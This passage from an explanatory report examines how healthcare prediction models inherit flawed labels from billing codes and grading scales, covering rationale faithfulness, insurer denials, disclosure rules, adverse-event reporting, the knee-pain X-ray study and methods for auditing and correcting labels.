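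Lovelace and colleagues contrast their lists with an earlier model that predicted heart disease partly from the word "daughter". Its developers read many notes and found that the word usually appeared when a daughter had brought the patient in, which suggested old age and poor health. A busy clinician couldn't be expected to work that out. But a list of codes has no entry for a patient who depends on a daughter, so the clue either disappears or becomes a diagnosis. The lists also leave out rare problems, because the model behind them used only codes that appeared at least 50 times in its training data.

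### Highlighted text in coding software

Software that proposes codes from clinical notes often explains each code by highlighting part of the note. Researchers judge this highlighted text, called a rationale, on plausibility (whether a person would accept it as support for the code) and faithfulness (whether the model relied on it).

In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), an annotator with a medical degree highlighted text that supported the codes assigned to 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, and found support for 2,223 of the 2,422 codes. The researchers attribute most of the gaps to mistakes by the original coders. They may overstate those mistakes, because hospital coders read the whole chart and the support for a code may be in another note.

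The table compares other highlights with the annotator's. F1 again combines precision and recall, this time for highlighted words or parts of words (tokens).

| Source of the highlights | F1 against the annotator |
|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, a coding model, top 200 tokens | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3, a language model | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, a language model | 37.3% |
| Second annotator, some codes in 13 summaries | 53.3% |

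PLM-ICD's highlights are its attention weights, which determine how much each token counts toward a code. The annotator marked only about 13 tokens per code, so a 200-token highlight that contained all 13 would still score only about 12%. The highlights were also poor in a fairer test, in which Li and colleagues reduced them to 50 tokens and used the 50 most common codes. PLM-ICD scored about 12%, when roughly 41% was possible.

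The annotator's highlights are an imperfect standard too. The highlights for long-term use of anticoagulants include aspirin and Plavix, which have separate codes in ICD-10-CM because they act on platelets.

The language models had an easier task than PLM-ICD. The researchers gave them a code and asked for the text related to it, so the highlights show what might justify a code that someone else had already assigned, not why a coding model chose it. The instructions also didn't mention that the note might not support the code, so a hospital that used such a tool to defend its claims might get a passage even for an unsupported code.

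To measure faithfulness, the researchers ran the coding models on altered notes:

sufficiency = accuracy on the full note − accuracy on the highlighted text alone

comprehensiveness = accuracy on the full note − accuracy without the highlighted text

If a model relied on its highlights, its performance should drop little when it sees only the highlighted text and a lot when that text is deleted. With only its top 200 tokens, 11% to 16% of the text, PLM-ICD lost about 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full list. The highlights therefore contained much of what the model needed. But deleting them hurt PLM-ICD less than it hurt one of the other models, probably because PLM-ICD could find relevant information in the remaining text. Highlighted text can therefore be enough for a model to assign a code even when other text also supports that code.

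A model with more convincing highlights can also be less accurate at assigning codes. Li and colleagues trained another model directly on Gemini's highlights. It matched the annotator better than PLM-ICD did (27% against 12%), but its F1 averaged over codes was lower (53.5% against 61.1%).

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) tested models on 61 discharge summaries where professional coders had marked the evidence for 586 codes. The best model, trained on similar markings, highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of cases, but exact matches were much less common. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged that about half of the highlights that missed the marked text completely still had the same meaning as that text.

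But the models also sometimes highlighted a drug as evidence for a diagnosis, such as acyclovir for shingles, or "anxiety" as evidence for depression. Acyclovir also treats other infections, and an American coder could not assign shingles from the prescription alone. Beckh and colleagues add that a drug given after the diagnosis doesn't explain it. The models learned that the words and the code occur together, which is often enough to predict the code but doesn't make the words a reason to assign it.

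The test left out the model's incorrect codes because no coder had marked evidence for them. A convincing highlight could do the most harm on these codes, since it might persuade a reviewer to accept one.

### Explanations in free text

A language model can explain a score in sentences, so its vocabulary isn't limited to the code list. How much the sentences add depends on the text the model has processed and which model's prediction it is explaining.

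If a language model receives only the woman's score and the table of contributions, it can restate the coded result in prose, writing that her risk is above average mainly because of low sodium. If it also reads her chart, it can add that she lives alone, which could help a nurse plan her discharge. But the model that produced the 18% score did not use this fact, so it would be false to cite her living alone as a reason for the score.

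When a language model reads the notes and makes the prediction itself, uncoded information, such as the fact that a patient lives alone, could affect the answer, and the explanation can include it. But if developers trained the model to predict a billing code, it still predicts who will get that code, however detailed its explanation is. The reasons it writes down also may not be the ones that determined its answer.

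Wang and colleagues trained and scored their models on lists of codes, so their coding experiments offer only indirect evidence about explanations. In one test with MIMIC-III, when they gave the larger model a few examples and told it to reason in writing before it answered, its F1 on the 50 most common codes rose from 8.0% to 18.2%. Without examples, written reasoning made little difference (10.0% against 10.6%). Writing out reasons can change the codes a model proposes, but better codes don't prove that the reasons are accurate. Researchers could check by deleting a stated reason from the notes and seeing whether the prediction changes, much as Li and colleagues did with highlighted text.

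### Reasons for a denial

When an American insurer refuses or reduces a payment, its electronic notice to the provider contains a claim adjustment reason code from a national list. Code 50, for example, means the insurer doesn't consider the service medically necessary. Code 197 means the provider lacked a required advance approval, and code 11 means the diagnosis doesn't fit the procedure. Remark codes can add detail. A hospital's billing software can use the codes to sort thousands of denials and select which to appeal.

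The codes give the reason for a decision but not how the insurer reached it. An insurer could use code 50 after a physician had studied the chart, or after a program had compared the length of a nursing home stay with a prediction. The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict had to go to court to seek records of how the company used the tool's predictions.

Since January 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and children's health insurance programs, and insurers on the federal marketplace to give a specific reason, not just a code, when they refuse prior authorization for anything other than drugs. They can, for example, cite the coverage criteria or explain what the documentation didn't show. A doctor can then respond by sending the missing evidence. But an insurer can write that the records don't show a need for daily nursing without mentioning that software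 flagged the request or what it was trained to predict.

Records of each step of a decision are more informative. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, describes documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The documents concern WISeR, a six-state pilot in which companies use AI to help review Medicare prior authorization requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

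That shows how much the human review mattered, which a denial code cannot show. It isn't an error rate for the AI, because a program could sensibly leave every doubtful request to a person. In the pilot's first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Part of the companies' pay comes from the savings on denials.

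### Disclosure rules for decision-support software

Hospitals also need information about a model before they start using it. ONC, the federal office that certifies electronic record software, introduced disclosure requirements for predictive tools in its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review. *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz, explains that the requirements cover tools that learn relationships from training data and produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. They apply only to predictive tools that developers choose to supply with their certified software.

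Since January 2025, these developers have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each tool. These attributes include who developed and paid for the tool, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists among them the tool's output, its intended use, and descriptions of the training and test data.

The list has no separate item for the label. A developer could describe a tool's output as "risk of sepsis" without stating that the sepsis cases in the training data were identified by billing codes. A detailed account of the data or the accuracy tests might reveal this, but the rule doesn't ensure that it will. The output description could be more useful for a score trained to predict cost, because a hospital could compare "predicted spending" with an intended use such as finding patients who need help.

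These requirements are about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, removes both the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule appeared in late October and takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. In a letter about the proposed rule, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label and said ONC had proposed eliminating 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule eliminates only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya's (2026) *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

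ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also says that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the disclosures, and that some commenters pointed out they were mainly useful to the staff who buy and oversee software.

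The commenters have the better argument, because a doctor on a night shift can't do much with a description of training data, while a purchasing committee can use it to reject the product. Still, removing the attributes doesn't take away a right to know the label, because the rule never clearly gave one. A hospital that wants to know the label will have to require its disclosure in the purchase contract, along with the details that developers have had to disclose until now.

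### Adverse-event reports

The FDA tracks problems with medical devices through its MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Each report is classified as a death, an injury or a malfunction.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. About 91% were malfunction reports. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943. This doesn't show that these products were unusually dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and their manufacturers may have reported problems more diligently.

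The reports contained little of what an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Both reports classified as deaths described deaths that had not been linked to the device. Babic and colleagues also point out that several typical AI problems are hard to classify as malfunctions. A model may work well overall but badly for one racial group, or become less accurate as the patient population changes, without any single event that looks like a breakdown.

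More detailed problem codes help somewhat. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorted the reported problems of 903 AI devices into 27 international categories, using MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. The table shows four of the categories, and a device can appear in more than one.

| Category | Devices with the problem | Of these, recalled |
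|---|---|---|
| Software | 38 | 11 |
| Usage | 31 | 12 |
| Output | 26 | 10 |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 |

A misleading prediction fits the output category, which covers results that differ from what was expected. The current system can therefore record that an AI device gave a wrong answer, but at this level of detail it can't record whether the cause was a faulty label, a change in the patients or ordinary model error. If a hospital used a cost prediction to measure need, the closest category might be usage, which covers failures to use a device as the manufacturer expected. The report would then point to the hospital's conduct, even if the developer had marketed the score for that purpose.

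People can also report an error only if they notice it. When a sepsis model misses a patient whom the clinicians also miss, nobody has a reason to file a report. Ren and colleagues found no reported problem in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, which could mean that most are safe or that their errors go unseen. Many of the prediction tools built into electronic records fall outside the FDA's device review, according to Nonalgorithmic.

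## Training and testing against evidence outside the billing record

Adverse-event reports miss errors that nobody notices. To find them, a hospital needs evidence about its patients that does not come from billing codes. Developers can also train on that evidence, and changing the label can make a large difference. When the manufacturer of the cost-based risk score tried a label that included health, the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%.

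### Where better labels come from

Laboratory results are the easiest alternative to use, because the record already stores them as timestamped numbers. They work only for conditions that a test can define, such as low sodium or kidney injury, and the developer has to choose a threshold. A model trained to predict sodium below 135 will flag many people that a model trained to predict sodium below 125 would not.

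Laboratory data also depend on what clinicians decide to test. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* cites a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. Some people are missing from electronic records altogether. According to the same review, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than privately insured White patients to have a primary care provider with an electronic record system.

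In a chart review, clinicians read the whole record and decide whether the patient had the condition. This takes expert time and written criteria. Outsiders can't judge the result without the criteria, and this is one weakness of the Blue Cross audit of anemia codes. Reviewers also can't find an illness that left no trace in the chart, and they may disagree about the evidence they do find.

Patients' own reports measure pain, fatigue or trouble climbing stairs more directly than anything a clinician writes. But someone has to collect these reports, and the people who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who don't. Two people with the same joint damage may also rate their pain differently because of mood, expectations or other illnesses.

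Language models can extract conditions from notes far faster than human reviewers can, and they can find conditions that coders left out. This requires access to the notes, a clear definition of the condition and a set of expert-reviewed charts for testing the model. The word "pneumonia" in a note is weak evidence that the patient had it, since the word also appears in "no sign of pneumonia" and "treat as pneumonia until the culture is back".

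The accuracy figures given earlier for language models are a poor guide to how well this works. Wang and colleagues' best model found 55% of the codes that hospital coders had assigned, but coders make mistakes, so this figure measures only agreement with them. Li and colleagues' best F1 of 37% measures how well a model finds supporting text for a code it has been given, not how well it identifies a patient's conditions. A hospital would have to test a model on its own reviewed charts.

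As with codes, even a low rate of false alarms can make most of the extracted labels wrong when a condition is rare.

Billing also shapes clinical notes. If a program prompts a physician to write "hyponatremia", the diagnosis appears in both the note and the claim, so the two will agree even if the patient's sodium was normal. Developers can reduce this problem by extracting findings and treatments from the notes, such as the sodium level or an order to limit fluids, and applying their own definition of the condition. This helps less when scribes or templates also fill in the findings.

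### Reading knee X-rays for pain

A developer can inherit a flawed label from medicine as well as from billing. Radiologists usually rate knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients tend to report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. Stress, isolation or other conditions outside the knee may make their pain worse, or the grade may miss physical damage in the knee.

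In 2021 a team that included two researchers from the 2019 cost study tested the second explanation. They used data on 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a federally funded study of Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The participants had regular X-rays and answered questions about pain during everyday movements. Each knee received a pain score based on those answers, from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain).

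The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people. Its main task was to predict the patient's pain score from the X-ray alone. During training it also predicted 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the standard grade, which encouraged it to learn medically relevant patterns. The researchers then tested it on 1,295 other people.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. To see how much of this gap a measure of severity explained, the researchers calculated the gap that remained among patients with the same severity on that measure.

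| Severity measure | Remaining racial gap | Racial gap explained | Income gap explained | Education gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – | – | – |
| Standard X-ray grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Model trained on pain | 6.1 points | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The model explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). It was still a weak predictor of a person's pain, accounting for 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grade.

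The result could affect who gets surgery. The researchers simulated a rule under which a knee would be considered for replacement if the patient had severe pain and the X-ray showed severe disease. When they replaced the standard grade with the model's score and kept the number of "severe" knees the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The effect on actual surgery is speculative because the researchers did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

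### What the knee study shows about inherited grades

If the researchers had trained the network to reproduce the radiologists' grade, a perfect model would have explained 9% of the racial gap in pain, as the grade did, and would have scored perfectly when tested against the grade. The images contained more information about pain than the grade did, and the usual features that radiologists score, including the grade, accounted for only 73% of the variation in the new model's predictions.

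Developers still have a practical reason to use the inherited label. Every hospital has X-rays paired with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find, according to slides on the study from the National Academies.

Predicting pain from an X-ray does not establish that the pain is in the knee, although the slides also make that argument. *Reading Race* (2021) showed that models can identify a patient's recorded race from medical images, with an AUROC of 0.91 for limb X-rays. A model could therefore explain part of the gap by identifying Black patients and predicting more pain for them. Models can also use differences in how images were made. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a case in which scanner identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels.

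The knee researchers checked for such shortcuts. The model's score still predicted pain after they accounted for race, income and education, and it predicted it better than the standard grade within each group. They found no sign that the score depended on image artifacts or on one recruitment site. These checks show that the model did more than recognize race, but racial cues could still have contributed to the 43%.

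In another experiment, the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, so the model could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did. Models trained on diverse sets of the same size explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to diversity, which could have taught the models about physical features that are more common in Black patients, but recognition of race could also account for some of it. The result without Black training patients is therefore the best evidence that the grade misses something in the knee.

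Nobody knows what that something is, because the researchers couldn't determine which features the network used. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the study gives no causal explanation for placing the source of the pain inside the knee, and note that it treats reported pain as the ground truth. Reported pain is a reasonable choice for a model meant to predict pain, but a surgeon needs to know whether a new joint would relieve it.

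Later work supports parts of the account but does not test the model itself. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients of the Emory health system in Georgia into three groups by X-ray grade, pain, age and other illnesses. One group had severe pain, typically 8 out of 10, but only moderate damage on X-ray. Black patients made up 54% of this group, compared with 29% of an older group with worse X-rays and less pain. After adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race, the high-pain group received knee replacements at 0.73 times the rate of the older group.

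This fits the idea that surgeons give more weight to the X-ray than to the pain. But Alkhatatbeh and colleagues had no data on income, insurance or patients' preferences, any of which could affect who has surgery. They also excluded the 40% of the original 33,553 patients who had no knee pain score within 90 days of the X-ray.

Other results suggest the grade is only part of the problem. *Are There Racial Disparities in Knee Symptoms and Articular Cartilage Damage* examined patients about to have surgery for a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. After adjustment, Black patients' pain scores were only 2.64 points worse on the same 100-point scale. Mental health, body mass index and age mattered more than race. *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* found that features scored from X-rays predicted pain slightly better than features from MRI,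 which shows much more of the joint. This makes it more plausible that ordinary X-rays contain overlooked information about pain.

### Correcting a count for known errors

New labels are expensive, and a hospital that only wants to know how common a condition is may not need one for every patient. If it knows how often coders miss the condition and how often they record it wrongly, it can work backward from the number of codes. The earlier formula for the chance of a code, solved for the condition, gives

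true prevalence = (coded prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a coded prevalence of 3.47% and the average error rates from the children's hospitals in Toronto and California,

(0.0347 + 0.984 − 1) / (0.203 + 0.984 − 1) = 0.0187 / 0.187 = 0.10

So 10% of patients have the condition, almost three times as many as were coded with it. The formula doesn't identify which patients the coders missed.

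The estimate is very sensitive to the error rates. If the specificity were 0.979 instead of 0.984, the estimate would be 7.5%. At 0.96, it would be negative, because false codes alone would exceed the number of codes in the data. A hospital therefore needs to measure specificity precisely, which means checking many patients who don't have the condition.

The formula also requires error rates that apply to the patients being counted. Suppose two hospitals are the same size and 10% of patients at each have the condition. Specificity is 0.984 at both, but coders at hospital A record cases almost three times as often as coders at hospital B.

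| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of the code | 0.300 | 0.106 | 0.203 |
| Coded prevalence | 4.44% | 2.50% | 3.47% |
| Estimate using average error rates | 15.2% | 4.8% | 10.0% |

The combined estimate is exactly right, but the correction makes hospital A appear to have three times as much illness as hospital B. The same thing happens within one hospital if coders treat two groups of patients differently. Using separate error rates for each hospital and group would solve the problem, but requires measuring those rates.

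### Combining many codes with a few better labels

Suppose a hospital can afford to collect good labels for 300 patients. That is too few to train a model with 100 inputs from scratch. A model trained on thousands of billing codes has precise weights, but they may be biased. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) offers a way to use the good labels and the codes together.

Her method assumes that the two prediction problems are mostly alike, so that only a few inputs need different weights. It works in two steps. The developer first trains a model on the plentiful proxy data, which gives a set of weights *b*. Then the developer uses the small set of true outcomes to choose final weights *w* that minimize

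average squared error on the true outcomes + λ × sum of |*w* − *b*|

The second term penalizes moving away from the proxy model. Because it adds up absolute differences, it tends to leave most weights unchanged and to adjust only those for which the true outcomes give strong evidence. The developer chooses λ by testing several values on true outcomes held back from training. A large λ keeps the proxy model, and a small one relies almost entirely on the true data.

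The advantage comes from having less to learn. Data from 300 patients can't reliably determine 100 weights, but may be enough to show that two are wrong. Bastani proved that when only a few weights differ, the method can match common alternatives, such as averaging the two models or training on both datasets while counting the true outcomes more heavily, with exponentially fewer true outcomes relative to the number of inputs. In simulations where many weights differed, her method was only slightly better than training on both datasets in this way.

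She tested it on diabetes risk, using records of 980 patients from two larger health care providers as the proxy data and 301 patients from a medium-sized provider as the true data. The combined model predicted diabetes diagnoses at the medium-sized provider better than any of the alternatives.

The changed weights also pointed to differences in recording. An obesity code appeared for 5.6% of patients at the larger providers but 0.9% at the smaller one, although recorded body mass index did not differ significantly. A physician told Bastani that coders vary widely in which diagnoses they enter. A code for impaired fasting glucose, an early warning of diabetes, appeared for 4.6% of patients at the larger providers and 0.6% at the smaller one, though diabetes diagnoses were about equally common, at 14% and 13%. Doctors at the smaller provider perhaps didn't want to ask patients to fast. For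 obesity, the simplest fix is to replace the code with body mass index.

However, the "true" outcome in this test was still a recorded diagnosis of diabetes, so the method corrected for differences between providers but not for diabetes that doctors had missed. To correct for missed cases, a developer would need laboratory results or reviewed charts for the smaller group.

Coding errors can also affect many weights. If coders miss half of all cases everywhere, every weight in a linear model is half what it should be. Bastani suggests first rescaling the proxy outcome so that the two outcomes are of similar size, which fixes an error that is the same for everyone. The second step suits errors that depend on a few inputs, such as the ward. If the errors depend on many inputs at once, neither step is likely to help much.

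### Learning when only some patients were tested

A hospital can review 300 charts picked at random, but it has test results only for the patients whose clinicians ordered the test. Clinicians order tests for people they suspect are ill, so labels based on test results are missing mainly for patients who didn't seem ill.

Training only on tested patients avoids the false negatives created by counting untested patients as healthy. In principle, the model estimates risk correctly if testing depends only on information the model also has. But this approach discards much of the data, and the model may do badly on the kinds of patients who are rarely tested.

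Developers can compensate for missing test results by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. A tested patient who had a 1% chance of being tested would count as 100 people. If that patient's result is unusual, it distorts the model, so the method is unstable when clinicians almost never test certain patients.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a method that keeps everyone in the training data. It first trains a provisional disease model on the tested patients and a second model that predicts each patient's chance of being tested, *t*. It then gives every patient a provisional label *q*. For tested patients this is the actual result, and for the others it is the disease model's current estimate. Next it retrains the disease model, whose prediction is *p*, to minimize

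L(*q*, *p*) + *q* × L(*y*, *p* × *t*)

Here L is the usual objective for yes-or-no predictions, and *y* is the recorded label, which is 0 for anyone without a test. The product *p* × *t* is the chance that a patient is ill and also gets tested, both of which are needed for a positive label. The method updates the provisional labels and repeats the process until the predictions settle.

The second term lowers the estimated risk for untested patients, and lowers it more for those who would usually have been tested. If two untested patients each have a provisional risk of 30%, the best new estimate after a single update is about 24% for a patient who had an 80% chance of being tested and about 29% for one who had a 10% chance. The estimated risk therefore falls less for patients in a group that clinicians undertest, which offsets some of the bias in the labels.

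In simulations and in a sepsis task based on MIMIC-III, the method reduced differences in ranking accuracy between groups without lowering overall accuracy. Chang and Wiens had to simulate the testing decisions because nobody knows the true labels of patients who were never tested. The method also assumes that the recorded inputs are enough to predict the disease and that a patient's group affects testing but not the disease. The first assumption fails if, for example, a doctor ordered a test because the patient looked gray and nobody recorded that. No method can learn from the data about types of patients whom clinicians never test.

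### An audit for a hospital

All these corrections need some reliable labels, so a hospital that uses a model trained on billing codes should start by collecting a few. For example, a hospital might have two sites and a model that predicts pneumonia at admission.

The hospital writes its own definition of the outcome before looking at the developer's. Here it might be "the patient has pneumonia on arrival, whether or not anyone has diagnosed it". The hospital also writes the criteria a reviewer will apply, such as certain symptoms together with a finding on a chest X-ray.

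Then the hospital gets the exact label from the developer and lists where the two differ. If the label is a pneumonia code on the final claim, it includes infections that patients caught in the hospital and cases that were still "probable" at discharge, but leaves out pneumonia that no clinician documented. If the developer won't disclose the label, the hospital can still take the next step, but it can't tell whether a poor result comes from the label or from something else in the model.

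Next it draws separate random samples of charts from stays with and without the code at each site. Reviewing only coded charts would reveal false codes but no missed cases. The reviewers should not see the codes or the model's scores, and two people should read some of the same charts to measure how often they agree. In this invented example, each site had 10,000 stays, and reviewers read 100 coded and 400 uncoded charts per site.

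| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a pneumonia code | 600 | 300 |
| Pneumonia confirmed in 100 coded charts | 85 | 90 |
| Pneumonia found in 400 uncoded charts | 12 | 24 |
| Estimated stays with pneumonia | 792 | 852 |
| Estimated share of pneumonia cases with a code | 64% | 32% |

The estimates have to be weighted by how many stays each reviewed chart represents. At site 1, 85% of the 600 coded stays is 510 cases, and 3% of the 9,400 uncoded stays is 282, so the sensitivity is 510 out of 792, or 64%. Adding up the reviewed charts without weighting them would give 85 out of 97, or 88%.

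Site 2 has half as many codes as site 1 but slightly more estimated pneumonia. A model that was trained on these codes and could tell the sites apart would tend to score patients at site 2 too low. The hospital can use the reviewed charts, with the same weights, to calculate the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value against pneumonia itself, and compare them with the values calculated against codes.

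It should do the same for groups of patients who may receive different care or coding, for instance by race, language or type of insurance. Small samples make the estimates imprecise. With only 12 missed cases found, the sensitivity at site 1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 75%. Sampling 500 charts for each of three groups at two sites would mean reviewing 3,000 charts, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each. A language model could reduce this work by screening the uncoded charts, as long as reviewers also read a random sample of the charts it rejected.

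If coding errors are similar across sites, the hospital may only need to adjust the predicted risks. If they differ as much as in this example, it should ask the developer to retrain the model on better labels, or stop using the score to compare patients between sites until this is done.

The hospital has to repeat the audit when coding changes. Code lists and Medicare's payment groups change every October, and the hospital may introduce a scribe or a program that searches for missing diagnoses at any time. Boston data on kidney failure from Rhee and colleagues show how wrong an estimate based on old error rates can be. In 2013, 547 of every 10,000 admissions involved a suspected infection and a kidney failure code. Correcting that number with the error rates from 2005 gives about 740 per 10,000, but only 260 met the clinical criteria. Reviewers should apply the same written criteria in every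 audit, so that a change in the results reflects the coding or the patients and not the reviewers' standards.
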